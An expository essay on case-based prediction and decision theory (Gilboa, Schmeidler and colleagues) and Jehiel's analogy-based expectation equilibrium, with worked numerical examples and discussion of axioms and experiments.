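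A Bayesian can object that the surviving histories have passed a test every year, while the case-based conjectures have passed none. Gilboa and colleagues reply that a prior spread evenly over histories covers every possible record, so some histories were bound to survive and deserve no credit for it. I find this convincing for an even prior, but the result then has little practical effect, because the surviving histories divide equally between yes and no and the cases settle the ranking from the start. The shift in weight changes predictions only if the prior favours some histories over others. The result also doesn't favour cases in particular, since any modest-sized set of conjectures that always bears on the next outcome would displace the Bayesian ones too.

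A Bayesian who knows something about the process can keep her share of the weight. Suppose she believes that the outcomes alternate between equal blocks of no and yes, and gives blocks of length $k$ a weight of $0.99/2^k$. If the true length is 3, the history with blocks of that length keeps its weight of about 0.124 forever, while the weight of the relevant cases shrinks.

But knowing the process is not always enough. Suppose she rightly believes that a coin lands heads with a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Any exact record of 20 tosses has a probability of at most 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%, and this limit falls with each further toss. The Bayesian share therefore shrinks again, although her theory is true. The problem is that the model represents her theory as a vast number of exact sequences, which the data rule out one by one. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that she predict the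 average number of heads instead, and they leave theories that assign probabilities to later work.

### Theories in random data

Rules can also gain weight when the data have no underlying pattern. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 41 times, and the predictor considers only two kinds of conjecture. Each rule has the form "from toss $i$ onwards, always heads" or "from toss $i$ onwards, always tails", and each case-based conjecture pairs two tosses and implies that they match. If each rule has a weight of 2 and each case-based conjecture a weight of 1, rules have a sixth of the total weight.

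After a run of $k$ tails, $k+1$ rules imply another tail, because the unbroken tails could have begun at any toss in the run or could begin with the next one. Only one rule implies a head, the rule that heads begin with the next toss and never stop. The case-based conjectures add one point for each past head or tail. Suppose the first eight tosses are H, H, T, H, H, T, H, H, and the next four are T, T, T, H.

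| Tosses so far | Cases, heads–tails | Rules, heads–tails | Total, heads–tails | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 6–2 | 6–2 | 12–4 | Heads |
| 9 | 6–3 | 2–4 | 8–7 | Heads |
| 10 | 6–4 | 2–6 | 8–10 | Tails |
| 11 | 6–5 | 2–8 | 8–13 | Tails |
| 12 | 7–5 | 4–2 | 11–7 | Heads |

Two tails in a row are enough to make "tails from now on" outweigh a record of six heads and four tails. One head then refutes all the rules that had gained from the run, and the past frequencies count for more again. In a long random series, runs of any length eventually turn up, so theories should occasionally gain weight and then lose it even when the data contain no pattern. Putting more weight on cases makes these false alarms rarer but makes the predictor slower to notice a real change, and the model doesn't determine the right balance.

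### September 11

The New York Stock Exchange closed for several days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The day before it reopened, a prominent market analyst predicted that the Dow would fall seven per cent, based on what had happened after similar attacks, above all Pearl Harbor, and he was about right. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (2020) begins with this story. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson argue that a week earlier the analyst would have used general theories of the market, but that he turned to past cases because all of those theories had given such an attack almost no probability.

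In the 2011 version of the unified model, Gilboa and colleagues had already sketched why a surprise might have this effect. Suppose 99% of the weight is on complete histories and 1% on cases and rules, and something happens that the prior gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. The surviving histories now have a total weight of about 0.0001, so the cases and rules that bear on the next outcome need only a hundredth of the original 1% to match them. In the published version, Gilboa and colleagues describe people who rely on cases and rules after a surprise until they can form a new probabilistic model.

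The 2020 model allows theories that assign probabilities, which fixes the problem with the coin. The support for an outcome $r$ is

$$W(r) = \sigma(\text{similar past cases with outcome } r) + \sum_t \nu(t)\,t(r),$$

where $\nu(t)$ is the predictor's current belief in theory $t$, $t(r)$ is the probability that the theory gives to $r$, and $\sigma$ measures how relevant a set of past cases is to the present problem. Dividing each $W(r)$ by their total gives probabilities. The beliefs $\nu$ follow Bayes's rule, so if $\sigma$ is always zero, the predictor is an ordinary Bayesian. The function $\sigma$ need not be additive. A hundred cases with the same outcome may bring her close to certainty, and a hundred more may add very little.

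Suppose an analyst has two theories. The "calm" theory gives a steep fall on any given day a probability of 1%, and the "turbulent" theory gives it 5%. Before the attack, she assigns the theories probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The calm theory gave the attack a probability of one in a million and the turbulent theory four in a million, so by Bayes's rule her probability for each theory becomes 0.5. Together they now give a steep fall a probability of 3%. If past attacks add 3 to the support for a steep fall and 1 to the support for anything else, adding the theories' 0.03 and 0.97 gives totals of 3.03 and 1.97, and the probability of a steep fall is 61%.

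The cases outweigh the theories in this prediction only because I gave the cases a total weight of 4. Bayes's rule rescales the beliefs in the theories, so they still add up to 1 after an event that was unlikely under every theory. Gilboa and colleagues describe all the theories losing weight after September 11, but their updating rule doesn't produce that loss. Without rescaling, the two theories would have a total weight of 1.6 millionths, and almost any similar case would outweigh them. With rescaling, the cases outweigh the theories only if the new problem is similar enough to past cases, as the reopening of the market was to the days after Pearl Harbor.

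Choosing the cases is not simple either. According to HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* (2025), a columnist in *Barron's* also cited Pearl Harbor that week, along with the fall of France, the Kennedy assassination and the Gulf War, to reassure readers that share prices had been resilient after such events. Pearl Harbor was therefore used to support both a forecast of a sharp fall on the first day and a reassurance about the market.

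People also differ in how they balance theories and cases. Gilboa and colleagues imagine three investors considering a start-up with a new cancer treatment. Suppose all three accept theories that put its chance of success at 60%.

| Investor | Remembered ventures | Weight of each | Estimated chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 1 failure | 0.1 | 55% |
| Sarah | 2 successes, 8 failures | 0.1 | 40% |
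| Rachel | 1 failure | 0.5 | 40% |

Sarah is more cautious than John because she has seen more, while Rachel is more cautious because she distrusts theories. Gilboa and colleagues show how to measure this distrust from her choices. Suppose one act lost 10 every time Rachel tried it but will gain 5 whichever theory is true, and another act is untried and will gain nothing. If she is indifferent between them, her past cases have a weight of 0.5 relative to her theories. The method requires her to imagine that past choices had paid off differently, which is strange. Gilboa and colleagues point out, though, that applications of standard theory often rely on hypothetical choices too.

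The predictor in the model can lose theories but never gain one, and this gap matters for the whole dispute. Gilboa and colleagues expect people to notice regularities in their cases, turn them into new theories and then rely less on the cases, but they leave this process to future work.

### Where a prior comes from

The case-based side's main reply to the Bayesian is that a prior needs a basis. Savage's theorem derives a prior from a person's consistent choices, but it doesn't determine which prior she should have. Spreading probability evenly over all histories doesn't help, because the next yes still has a probability of one half after a hundred yeses in a row. Any more useful prior favours some histories, and the reason for favouring them has to be something like a rule or an analogy.

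Choosing a prior to guard against the worst case doesn't help. Gilboa and colleagues consider a predictor who picks her weights to minimise her errors in the worst possible history. Whichever outcome her weights favour, there is a history in which it doesn't occur. The safest weights therefore never favour one outcome over another, and she ends up guessing at random.

A Bayesian can answer that the case-based predictor implicitly has a prior too. In the 2009 paper, Gilboa and colleagues show that for any set of probabilistic predictions, there is a prior that reproduces them. The prior probability of each history is the product of the predictions made along it. Suppose someone counts past cases and adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so that after $n$ observations with $m$ yeses she gives the next yes a probability of $(m+1)/(n+2)$. The history yes, yes, yes then has a prior probability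 of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and yes, yes, no has 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. A Bayesian who starts with the prior built this way makes the same forecasts as the person who counts.

This shows that the two methods can agree, but not which one produces the predictions. Here the counting came first and the prior followed from it. With 100 yes-or-no observations there are about 10³⁰ possible histories, and nobody assigns probabilities to them one at a time.

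Bayesians have a better answer: the choice of prior often stops mattering. The two predictors who gave the "always on" rule prior probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and one in a million both reached 99.9%, and the more sceptical one needed only ten more observations. The case-based predictor has no advantage here, since she has to learn her similarity function from data too. Pomatto and Sandroni follow Bruno de Finetti in treating a prior as a personal judgment that has to be coherent but needs no further justification.

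The answer is weaker when there is little data. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many individual histories, so the predictor has to decide in advance which patterns count as possible laws, and no evidence can raise the probability of one she has put at zero. Even when both predictors give the true rule some probability at the start, after ten observations one gives it 51% and the other 0.1%. For questions like whether a revolution will succeed, there may be only ten comparable cases.

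## The view that choice can rest on remembered outcomes without probabilities

A person who has no basis for a prior may still have to act. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) argue that people can choose directly from remembered results. Their example is a couple who ask for references when choosing one of three nannies. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, the couple would list the possible states of the world, give each one a probability, and hire the candidate with the highest probability-weighted payoff. Each state has to specify how all three candidates would turn out, and the couple can't easily finish the list because a nanny can disappoint in ways they haven't thought of.

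In their theory, a case has three parts: a problem $q$, the act $a$ that someone chose, and the result $r$. The cases a person knows, her own or other people's, make up her memory $M$. When she faces a new problem $p$, each act scores

$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r),$$

where $s(p,q)$ is the similarity of the old problem to the new one, between 0 and 1, and $u(r)$ is the utility of the result, a number for how desirable it was. The sum covers only the cases in which someone chose $a$, and the person picks the act with the highest score.

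Gilboa and Schmeidler's political example is President Clinton's decision whether to send troops to Bosnia. Supporters cited the Gulf War and opponents cited Vietnam. Suppose everyone gives the Gulf War a utility of 5 and Vietnam −10. An adviser who puts their similarities to Bosnia at 0.8 and 0.2 gives "send troops" a score of 2, while one who puts them at 0.4 and 0.5 gives it −3. The advisers agree on what happened in both wars and how good or bad it was, but they make different recommendations because they judge the similarities differently.

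### The aspiration level

An act that nobody has tried has no cases, so it scores 0. A tried act therefore ranks above an untried one if its past results had positive utility, and below it if they had negative utility. For this reason, Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret zero utility as the *aspiration level*, the payoff that the decision maker regards as satisfactory. We can show this level explicitly by writing utility as the payoff minus an aspiration level $H$.

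Suppose every past problem has similarity 1 to the present one. The decision maker has tried act $a$ ten times and got 4 each time, and has tried act $b$ once and got 6.

| Aspiration level | Score of a | Score of b | Score of an untried act | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 6 | 0 | a |
| 5 | −10 | 1 | 0 | b |
| 7 | −30 | −1 | 0 | The untried act |

She switches from $a$ to $b$ when the aspiration level passes 34/9, or about 3.8, and from $b$ to an untried act when it passes 6. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes no choice in expected utility theory, but it does here because the aspiration level is subtracted ten times from the total for $a$, once from the total for $b$ and never from the total for the untried act.

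At level 0 she also never learns what the untried act would yield, because each further 4 adds to $a$'s lead. She keeps choosing $a$ even if the alternative would yield 100. Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing, meaning that people stop searching once an option is good enough. If she has only $a$ and $b$ to choose from and her level stays at 7, she switches between them. Every choice of $a$ lowers its score by 3 and every choice of $b$ lowers its score by 1, so in the long run she chooses $b$ three times as often. The same formula can thus describe a person who sticks to one option or a person who seeks variety, depending on the aspiration level.

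### How the theory differs from expected utility

Expected utility theory and case-based decision theory both rank acts by a weighted sum of utilities. Expected utility theory evaluates every act in every state, with weights that add up to 1. Case-based decision theory evaluates each act only on the past cases in which it was chosen, weighted by similarity, and these weights need not add up to any fixed number. A case-based decision maker therefore needs utilities only for results she knows about, and doesn't need to imagine what another act would have brought. She learns by adding cases to her memory, while a Bayesian learns by ruling out states.

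The list of states grows quickly. If each of the three nannies could turn out in four ways, there are 4³ = 64 states. Savage's theorem also requires a person to rank every conceivable act, or every way of assigning one of the four outcomes to each of the 64 states. There are 4⁶⁴ such acts, about 3 × 10³⁸, but the couple can choose only three of them.

A theory that leaves out imagined outcomes can also leave out relevant information. In an example from *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time, and hears on the way that road B is closed. If her aspiration level is high enough to make an ordinary trip unsatisfactory, the formula selects road B the following week. Gilboa and Schmeidler fix this by adding a hypothetical case to her memory, in which she took road B and arrived late. But this brings back the hypothetical reasoning that the theory was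 meant to avoid, and makes it easier to fit the theory to any choice.

Gilboa and Schmeidler propose their theory for what they call structural ignorance, where the problem does not come with states and the decision maker can't easily construct them, as in hiring a nanny or intervening in a war. They don't claim that it is better everywhere. Expected utility theory fits Savage's own example well, in which a cook decides whether to break a sixth egg straight into a bowl that holds five good ones. The states there are "fresh" and "rotten".

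### What the axioms take as observed

Just as Savage's theorem derives a person's probabilities from their preferences among acts, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms make it possible to derive a person's similarity function from how they would rank the acts under many different memories. An outsider could observe these rankings, at least in principle.

In the 1995 version, the past problems and acts stay fixed and only the results vary, so each act can be treated as a list of results, one for each problem in which the person chose it. Suppose she chose $a$ in one past problem and $b$ in another, and would now be indifferent between them if $a$ had brought a utility of 3 and $b$ a utility of 2. Then three times the first problem's similarity to the present one equals twice the second's, so the second problem is 1.5 times as similar to the present one as the first.

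That derivation takes the utilities as given, which is a limitation because people may not value money in proportion to its amount, and some results, such as a holiday, aren't numbers at all. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, derive similarity and utility together. Suppose a person is indifferent between $a$ and $b$, where a better result in one past case would favour $a$ and a better result in another would favour $b$. Suppose also that she remains indifferent when the first result improves from poor to fair and the second improves by a certain step. If, starting from a different memory, that same step in the second case exactly offsets an improvement from good to excellent in the first, then the two improvements in the first case must be equal in utility. The central axiom requires that improvements found equal in this way are never found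 unequal when measured against other cases.

With three or more acts, Gilboa and colleagues also had to rule out cycles. They knew of no condition that was both necessary and sufficient for this, so they assumed diversity. As in prediction, diversity is restrictive. An investor who may sell 100, 200 or 300 shares will often rank 200 between the other two, whatever she remembers, which violates diversity.

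The 2001 book applies the ranking theorem to acts instead of eventualities. Rankings alone leave the zero of a support table arbitrary. Gilboa and Schmeidler set the zero with an extra axiom, specificity, which requires two memories that contain the same cases involving $a$ and $b$ to rank $a$ and $b$ the same way. Each case then supports or counts against only the act chosen in it, and every other act gets 0. But repeating whole cases can't separate similarity from utility, since a support of 6 could come from a similarity of 1 and a utility of 6, or from 0.5 and 12. To separate them, the person has to consider the same case with a different result.

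All of these derivations therefore depend on hypothetical memories. Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that a person who already knows her own tastes and similarity judgments can apply the formula to her actual memory, and that only an outsider trying to measure her similarity function needs to ask about hypothetical ones.

### Totals or averages

Many people would say that $b$, which yielded 6, is better than $a$, which yielded 4. A variant of the theory also ranks $b$ above $a$. It applies the similarity-weighted average from the house-price example to the utilities of each act's results, and gives 0 to an act with no similar cases. In the example, $b$ beats $a$ by 6 to 4 at aspiration level 0, by 1 to −1 at level 5 and by −1 to −3 at level 7. The level no longer affects the comparison between $a$ and $b$ and only determines when she prefers something untried.

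The average rule suits problems that recur in nearly the same form, where it resembles estimating a frequency. It works badly when memory holds only distantly similar cases. If the only case for an act has a similarity of 0.001 and a utility of 6, the act scores 6, as it would with a perfect match, but at a similarity of zero the score drops to 0. Under the total rule the act scores 0.006, and the score falls smoothly to 0 as similarity does. The average rule also can't be written as a support table, because the weight of each case depends on which other cases are in memory.

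Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the average and the total may answer different questions. Mary eats out every day and gets bored easily. When a visitor asks for the best restaurant in town, she names the one with the highest average. She doesn't go there herself that evening, because she ate there yesterday and its total has fallen.

### Learning from similar acts

The basic formula gives every untried act the same score, which is often absurd. Someone looking for a house may never have lived in the one she is viewing, but she may have lived on the same street. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, let each act draw on every past case, with similarity defined over pairs of a problem and an act:

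$$U'(a)=\sum_{(q,b,r)\in M} s\big((p,a),(q,b)\big)\,u(r).$$

They use pairs because the two parts can interact. For example, driving on the left in New York is more like driving on the right in London than driving on the left in London.

Suppose a new act $c$ has a similarity of 0.5 to the one past use of $b$ and none to the uses of $a$. At aspiration level 5, $c$ scores 0.5, behind $b$ but well ahead of $a$. At level 7, $b$'s result is disappointing and counts against $c$ too, so $c$ scores −0.5 and she tries something unlike both $a$ and $b$.

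The extension is most useful when acts lie on a scale. A seller who can name any price will never have tried most of them, but she can learn a good deal about $20.01 from an offer at $20. The strength of the inference can also depend on the result. If nobody buys at $10, nobody will buy at $12, but a sale at $10 is only weak evidence about $12. To allow for this, Gilboa and Schmeidler compare whole cases, including their results. In another of their examples, a person who has used drinks machines expects her first sandwich machine to produce a sandwich, although no machine has ever given her one.

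### When aspirations adjust

A decision maker who settles for 4 forever when she could have 9 doesn't seem very rational. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) argue that the problem is her fixed aspiration level. They study a person who repeatedly faces the same finite set of acts. Each act's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution that she doesn't know, with a finite mean and variance.

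Her aspiration level is *realistic* if it moves towards the best average payoff that any act has given so far. For example, she might set each new level halfway between the old level and that average. Suppose $a$ always gives a payoff of 4, $b$ gives 6 and $c$ gives 9, and she tries new acts in alphabetical order.

| Period | Level and choice, starting from 7 | Level and choice, starting from 20 |
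| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7, chooses a | 20, chooses a |
| 2 | 5.5, chooses b | 12, chooses b |
| 3 | 5.75, chooses b | 9, chooses c |
| 4 | 5.88, chooses b | 9, chooses c |

If her level starts at 7, it approaches 6 from below, so $b$ always satisfies her and she never tries $c$. If it starts at 20, she is still dissatisfied after trying two acts and goes on to find the best one. Gilboa and Schmeidler call a high starting level static *ambitiousness*. They prove that, for any given payoff distributions and any probability below 1, a high enough starting level makes the best acts' share of her choices approach 100% with at least that probability, but no single starting level is high enough for every problem.

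Dynamic ambitiousness avoids this difficulty by having the person occasionally raise her level to a fixed amount above the best average so far. If the person stuck on $b$ does this once, setting her level at 7, both $a$ and $b$ have negative scores and she tries $c$. Later increases will sometimes send her back to $a$ or $b$, so they must become rarer without ever stopping, for instance by happening in periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The share of periods in which she chooses a best act then approaches 100% with probability 1, whatever the payoff distributions and wherever she started. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that continuing to raise the level from time to time is more important than starting with a high one.

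Both properties are necessary. If her level is realistic but not ambitious, she can end up staying with whatever she happened to try first. An ambitious level that is not realistic leaves her dissatisfied with every act. For example, if her level stayed at 100, the three acts would disappoint her by 96, 94 and 91, and she would choose each about a third of the time.

The results also depend on how she remembers and uses past payoffs. A high starting level works only if she judges old payoffs by her current level. If she remembered only how disappointed she felt at the time, an early trial of the best act could count against it permanently. She also has to choose by totals and adjust her level by averages. If she chose by averages too, a few unlucky early payoffs could make her abandon the best act permanently.

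These theorems show that case-based choice need not be short-sighted, but only for a problem that recurs unchanged, which isn't the kind the theory was designed for. They also cover only the long-run share of choices and put no limit on what the person loses while learning. A government deciding on a military intervention won't get hundreds of tries, so its aspiration level strongly affects the choice, and neither theorem helps to set that level.

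### Rewriting one theory as the other

A sceptic might suspect that case-based choice is expected utility in disguise. The translation is possible in both directions.

Expected utility becomes a form of case-based choice if we fill memory with one hypothetical case for each combination of state and act, and set each case's similarity equal to the probability of its state. Suppose the cook thinks the sixth egg has a 90% chance of being fresh. Breaking it into the bowl gives a utility of 10 if it is fresh and 0 if it is rotten, while using a separate dish gives 9 if it is fresh and 7 if it is rotten.

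| Hypothetical case | Similarity | Utility | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh, bowl | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Rotten, bowl | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh, dish | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Rotten, dish | 0.1 | 7 | 0.7 |

The bowl scores 9 and the dish 8.8, which are their expected utilities. If the cook learns something that rules out a state, cases from that state get a similarity of zero.

Conversely, a suitable prior can explain almost any case-based choice. The person who stays with $a$ at aspiration level 0 might believe that $b$ usually pays less than 4 and that its single payoff of 6 was luck. Matsui (2000), in *Expected utility and case-based reasoning*, proved a formal equivalence between the two theories without using hypothetical cases.

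Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that we probably can't choose between the theories in general from observed behaviour, and that each is better understood as a language for building specific theories. This is reasonable, but the equivalence depends on the freedom to choose the states, cases and beliefs after seeing the behaviour. Once we fix the description, the theories can make different predictions. If the person knows that each act always pays the same amount, no prior can make 4 better than 6, so an expected utility maximiser must choose $b$. The case-based decision maker with an aspiration level of 0 still chooses $a$. A defender of expected utility could reply that the person enjoys what is familiar, but that changes the description of the outcomes.

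The book also compares the two theories more informatively, treating both as special cases of a table that shows how much each past case supports each act. In one version of expected utility, each past case adds to the probabilities of the states, so it bears on every act, including those nobody chose at the time. An imagined result then counts as much as an experienced one, whereas in the basic case-based formula it counts only if someone adds it to memory. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, and the case-based version that compares whole cases can give imagined results any intermediate weight.

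Gilboa and Schmeidler also reject the idea that only one of the theories is rational. They call an act rational if the person wouldn't regret it after hearing the analysis explained, without learning any new information. By this test, Clinton could accept Savage's axioms and still rely on Vietnam and the Gulf War without embarrassment, if nobody could tell him which prior to use.

### Case-based beliefs that allow for doubt

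Another approach keeps probabilities but derives them from cases, as Billot and colleagues' rule does. *Case-based belief formation under ambiguity* (Eichberger and Guerdjikova, 2010) extends that rule to *ambiguity*, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Its predictor derives a set of probability distributions from each database. The set can change as the number of observations grows, so a doctor with one record of a recovery can be less sure than a doctor with a hundred.

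Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2013), in *Ambiguity, data and preferences for information*, apply this to choice. Their decision maker ranks combinations of an action and a data set by a weighted average of the worst and best expected utilities that her set of beliefs allows. They derive this rule from her preferences and distinguish ambiguity caused by too few observations from ambiguity caused by observations that differ too much from one another. With no ambiguity, her beliefs are Billot and colleagues' similarity-weighted frequencies.

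Suppose one operation succeeded in 6 of 10 past cases and another in 60 of 100, all equally similar to the present patient. Success is worth 100 and failure 0. The similarity-weighted success rate is 60% for both. A cautious doctor might consider anything from 40% to 80% possible for the first operation, but only 55% to 65% for the second. If she gives the worst case three quarters of the weight and the best case one quarter, the first operation is worth 50 and the second 57.5, so she prefers the one with the longer record. If the hundred patients had varied widely in age and health, her range for the second might be 45% to 75%, and its value would fall to 52.5.

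The original case-based formula also responds to the length of the record, but for a different reason. At an aspiration level of 50, the first operation scores 100 and the second 1,000. At a level of 70, they score −100 and −1,000, so the doctor prefers the first operation, whose shorter record contains fewer disappointments.

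## Predicting other people by grouping similar situations

Predicting what another person will do differs from predicting the course of an illness, because the other person is making predictions too. Game theorists study such situations as *games*, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Their standard solution is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which each player's plan is a best reply to the others' plans. To reach one, players usually need to predict correctly what the others will do in every situation. Few people have enough experience for that, so a natural shortcut is to treat similar situations as if they were the same.

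The economist Philippe Jehiel (2005), in *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, made this shortcut into a solution of its own. Each player sorts the situations in which others act into groups. She knows how often others choose each act in a group as a whole, but not how their choices differ between the situations in it. She expects the average behaviour of the group in every one of its situations, and chooses what is best for her given that expectation. In equilibrium, the averages must also be correct:

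$$\beta(G) = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} P(k)\,\sigma(k)}{\sum_{k \in G} P(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is how often situation $k$ comes up, $\sigma(k)$ gives the frequencies of the other player's acts there, and $\beta(G)$ is what the player expects in every situation in group $G$. Situations that come up often therefore shape her expectations about rare ones in the same group.

### Trusting the wrong person half the time

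Suppose a player must decide whether to trust someone in two equally frequent situations. The other player always cooperates in situation 1 and always defects in situation 2, because each is his best act in that situation. Trusting him yields 4 if he cooperates and −3 if he defects, and not trusting him yields 0.

| Situation | What he does | What she expects from trust | What trust pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
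| 1 | Cooperates | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | Defects | 0.5 | −3 |

If she groups the two situations, she expects him to cooperate half the time in each, so trusting him seems worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. She trusts him in both and loses 3 whenever situation 2 occurs. If she treated them separately, she would trust him only in situation 1 and earn 2 per encounter on average instead of 0.5. Her belief that he cooperates half the time is true overall, and her only mistake is applying it to each situation.

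Her mistake can also make her too cautious. If situation 2 made up 70% of encounters, trusting would seem worth −0.9 on average, so she would never trust anyone and would miss the gain of 4 in situation 1. She trusts only if situation 1 makes up more than 3/7 of encounters.

A case-based decision maker who treats both situations as fully similar, with an aspiration level of 0, would also trust in both once her remembered payoffs from trust added up to more than zero. If the loss from misplaced trust then rose to 6, Jehiel's player, who predicts the other player's acts, would immediately value trust at −1 and stop. The case-based player, who relies on remembered payoffs, would go on trusting until enough new losses had accumulated.

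### Where the averages come from

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, describes a large population in which each person plays once. A newcomer receives the frequencies from past play and chooses her best reply, without needing to know what the others want or how they reason. Her choices then become part of the data for later players. The steady states of this process are exactly the analogy-based expectation equilibria, and every finite game has at least one. Jehiel leaves open when the process settles down.

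Jehiel assumes that a player who knows only the average behaviour across a group of situations expects that behaviour in every one of them. Other expectations would also fit what she knows, but Jehiel's main defence of the assumption is that this is the simplest theory that does.

The averages can depend on a player's own choices, as in one of Jehiel's examples, retold here as a story about a poacher and a warden. The poacher hunts in the north wood or the south wood, and the warden follows her when he sees her tracks. She knows how often he patrols each wood, but not that he follows her. Her payoff from hunting in the north is 4 if he is in the south and 0 if he is in the north. Her payoff from hunting in the south is 2 if he is in the north and 1 if he is in the south.

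If she always went to the same wood, he would always be there too, and she would prefer the other one. In equilibrium she therefore goes north 60% of the time. The warden is then also in the north 60% of the time, which makes both woods seem to be worth 1.6. In fact he is always in the wood she chooses, so she gets 0 in the north and 1 in the south, or 0.4 on average. If she knew that he followed her, she would always go south and get 1.

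The poacher could notice that her payoffs fall short of the 1.6 she expects. The trusting player couldn't detect her mistake from her average payoff, because she expects 0.5 per encounter and gets 0.5. She would have to compare her results in the two situations. *Paying attention to payoffs in analogy-based learning* (2012) examines equilibria in which players' payoffs must also match their expectations. In one class of games where buyers tend to overpay, mistakes can persist despite this requirement if the players start with an incorrect prior. With a correct prior, their overall expectations are correct.

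### Passing, haggling and betting

Grouping can explain some behaviour that standard theory can't. In the *centipede game*, two players alternate turns, and on each turn the player either takes, which ends the game, or passes. Suppose there are ten turns, A moves first, and taking at turn $k$ gives the taker $k+2$ and the other player $k-1$. If nobody takes, A gets 13 and B gets 10.

At turn 10, B does better by taking, which gives B 12 instead of 10. A should therefore take at turn 9 to get 11 instead of 9. The same reasoning leads back to turn 1, where A takes 3 and leaves B with nothing. People in experiments don't play this way.

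Suppose instead that each player treats all the other's turns as one group, and that play reaches turn 10, where B takes. B has passed four times out of five, so A expects him to pass 80% of the time. At turn 9 she would get 11 by taking and expects 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 13 = 12.2 from passing, so she passes. Passing also looks better at each of her earlier turns. B has seen A pass every time, so he expects her to keep passing and waits until turn 10 to take. Each player is right about how often the other passes on average, and both cooperate almost to the end.

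The game can't end in the middle. If B took at turn 6, A would have passed on all her turns, so B would expect her always to pass and would do better to wait. Long games also favour cooperation. In a two-turn game, B would never pass, so A would take at once.

Jehiel applies the same idea to bargaining. In an *ultimatum*, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Standard theory predicts a very unequal offer, but people in experiments propose more equal ones. In ordinary bargaining, a person who refuses a poor offer can make a counter-offer, so poor offers often fail. If bargaining is much more common than ultimatums and proposers group the two, they expect poor offers to fail in ultimatums as well. This explanation doesn't assume that proposers care about fairness, but it doesn't rule that out either.

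Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, extended the concept to games in which players have private information, including bets where one person's gain is the other's loss. Standard theory predicts no such bets between people with the same prior, because an opponent's willingness to bet suggests that the bet favors the opponent. In a later version by Jehiel, players know only how often people bet when they would win and how often they bet when they would lose. In one setting these rates are 64% and 14%. Someone who can't tell a winning scenario from an equally likely losing one then bets if 0.14 times the possible gain exceeds 0.64 times the possible loss, so the gain must be more than about 4.6 times the loss. Two people with different information can both see such odds, so some bets take place, but people with the same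 information never bet.

### Who chooses the groups

Different groupings lead to different predictions, so the theory could fit a great deal of behaviour if a researcher were free to choose the groupings after seeing the behaviour. Jehiel acknowledges this and suggests several sources for the groupings.

Whoever decides which statistics to publish may also determine the groups. Auction sites, for example, often publish past bids without describing the bidders. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays her own bid, a strong bidder facing one weaker rival then assumes the rival is of average strength and bids more than she needs to. Jehiel showed in 2011 that this raises more money than a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and that the item still goes to the person who values it most. The seller therefore has a reason to publish only the combined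 figures.

The groups may also reflect what players notice. Someone who explains behaviour by character rather than circumstances will group together everything a certain type of person does. Or a player may have detailed data but group situations so that she has less to learn. If she uses many small groups, she has too few observations of each, but the average of a large group is a poor guide to any particular situation in it. A 2024 paper by Jehiel and Erik Mohlin builds on this trade-off.

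In another 2024 paper, Jehiel and Giacomo Weber borrow clustering from machine learning. Players sort games into a fixed number of groups, and the grouping is stable if the behaviour in each game is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. The difficulty is that the grouping affects how people play, and so changes the behaviour they are trying to group.

Adding a third situation to the trust example is enough to show this. Suppose that in situation 3 the other player defects if she trusts him, and cooperates to win her over if she doesn't. Situations 1 and 3 are equally frequent, situation 2 is twice as frequent as either, and she sorts the three situations into two groups.

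| Grouping | Her choice in situation 3 | His choice in situation 3 | Situation it now resembles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 with 1 | Trusts | Defects | 2 |
| 3 with 2 | Doesn't trust | Cooperates | 1 |

If she groups situation 3 with situation 1, he cooperates at least half the time in that group, so she trusts him. If she groups it with situation 2, he cooperates at most a third of the time, so she doesn't trust him. Either way, situation 3 ends up in the wrong group, so neither grouping is stable. Grouping situations 1 and 2 together isn't stable either. When no grouping is stable, Jehiel and Weber let players mix between groupings. In other environments, several groupings are stable, so people can settle on different ones and keep different beliefs.

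In a related result, the economist Christoph March shows that people who learn from their predecessors' decisions in several kinds of setting come to behave rationally in the long run if and only if they tell the settings apart and receive rich feedback after each round. With limited feedback, they may imitate predecessors who knew nothing.

### Testing the idea in the laboratory

The simplest test is in *Feedback Spillover and Analogy-based Expectations* (Steffen Huck, Jehiel and Tom Rutter, 2011). Each subject played as either the row player or the column player in two different games, which came up equally often. Subjects got feedback on the past choices of people in the other role. Some saw how often each choice was made across both games combined, others saw this separately for each game, and others got the raw record and had to process it themselves.

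When subjects saw combined frequencies, their long-run play settled on the analogy-based expectation equilibrium. When they had the information for each game, they played closer to Nash equilibrium if that information was easily accessible, and closer to the analogy-based equilibrium if it was not.

Subjects who saw only combined frequencies had little basis for separating the games, so their behaviour mainly shows that people apply an average to each situation it covers. The behaviour of subjects who saw the raw records is better evidence that people group situations on their own. But subjects could only combine the two games or keep them apart, so the experiment can't show which groups people form when many are possible.

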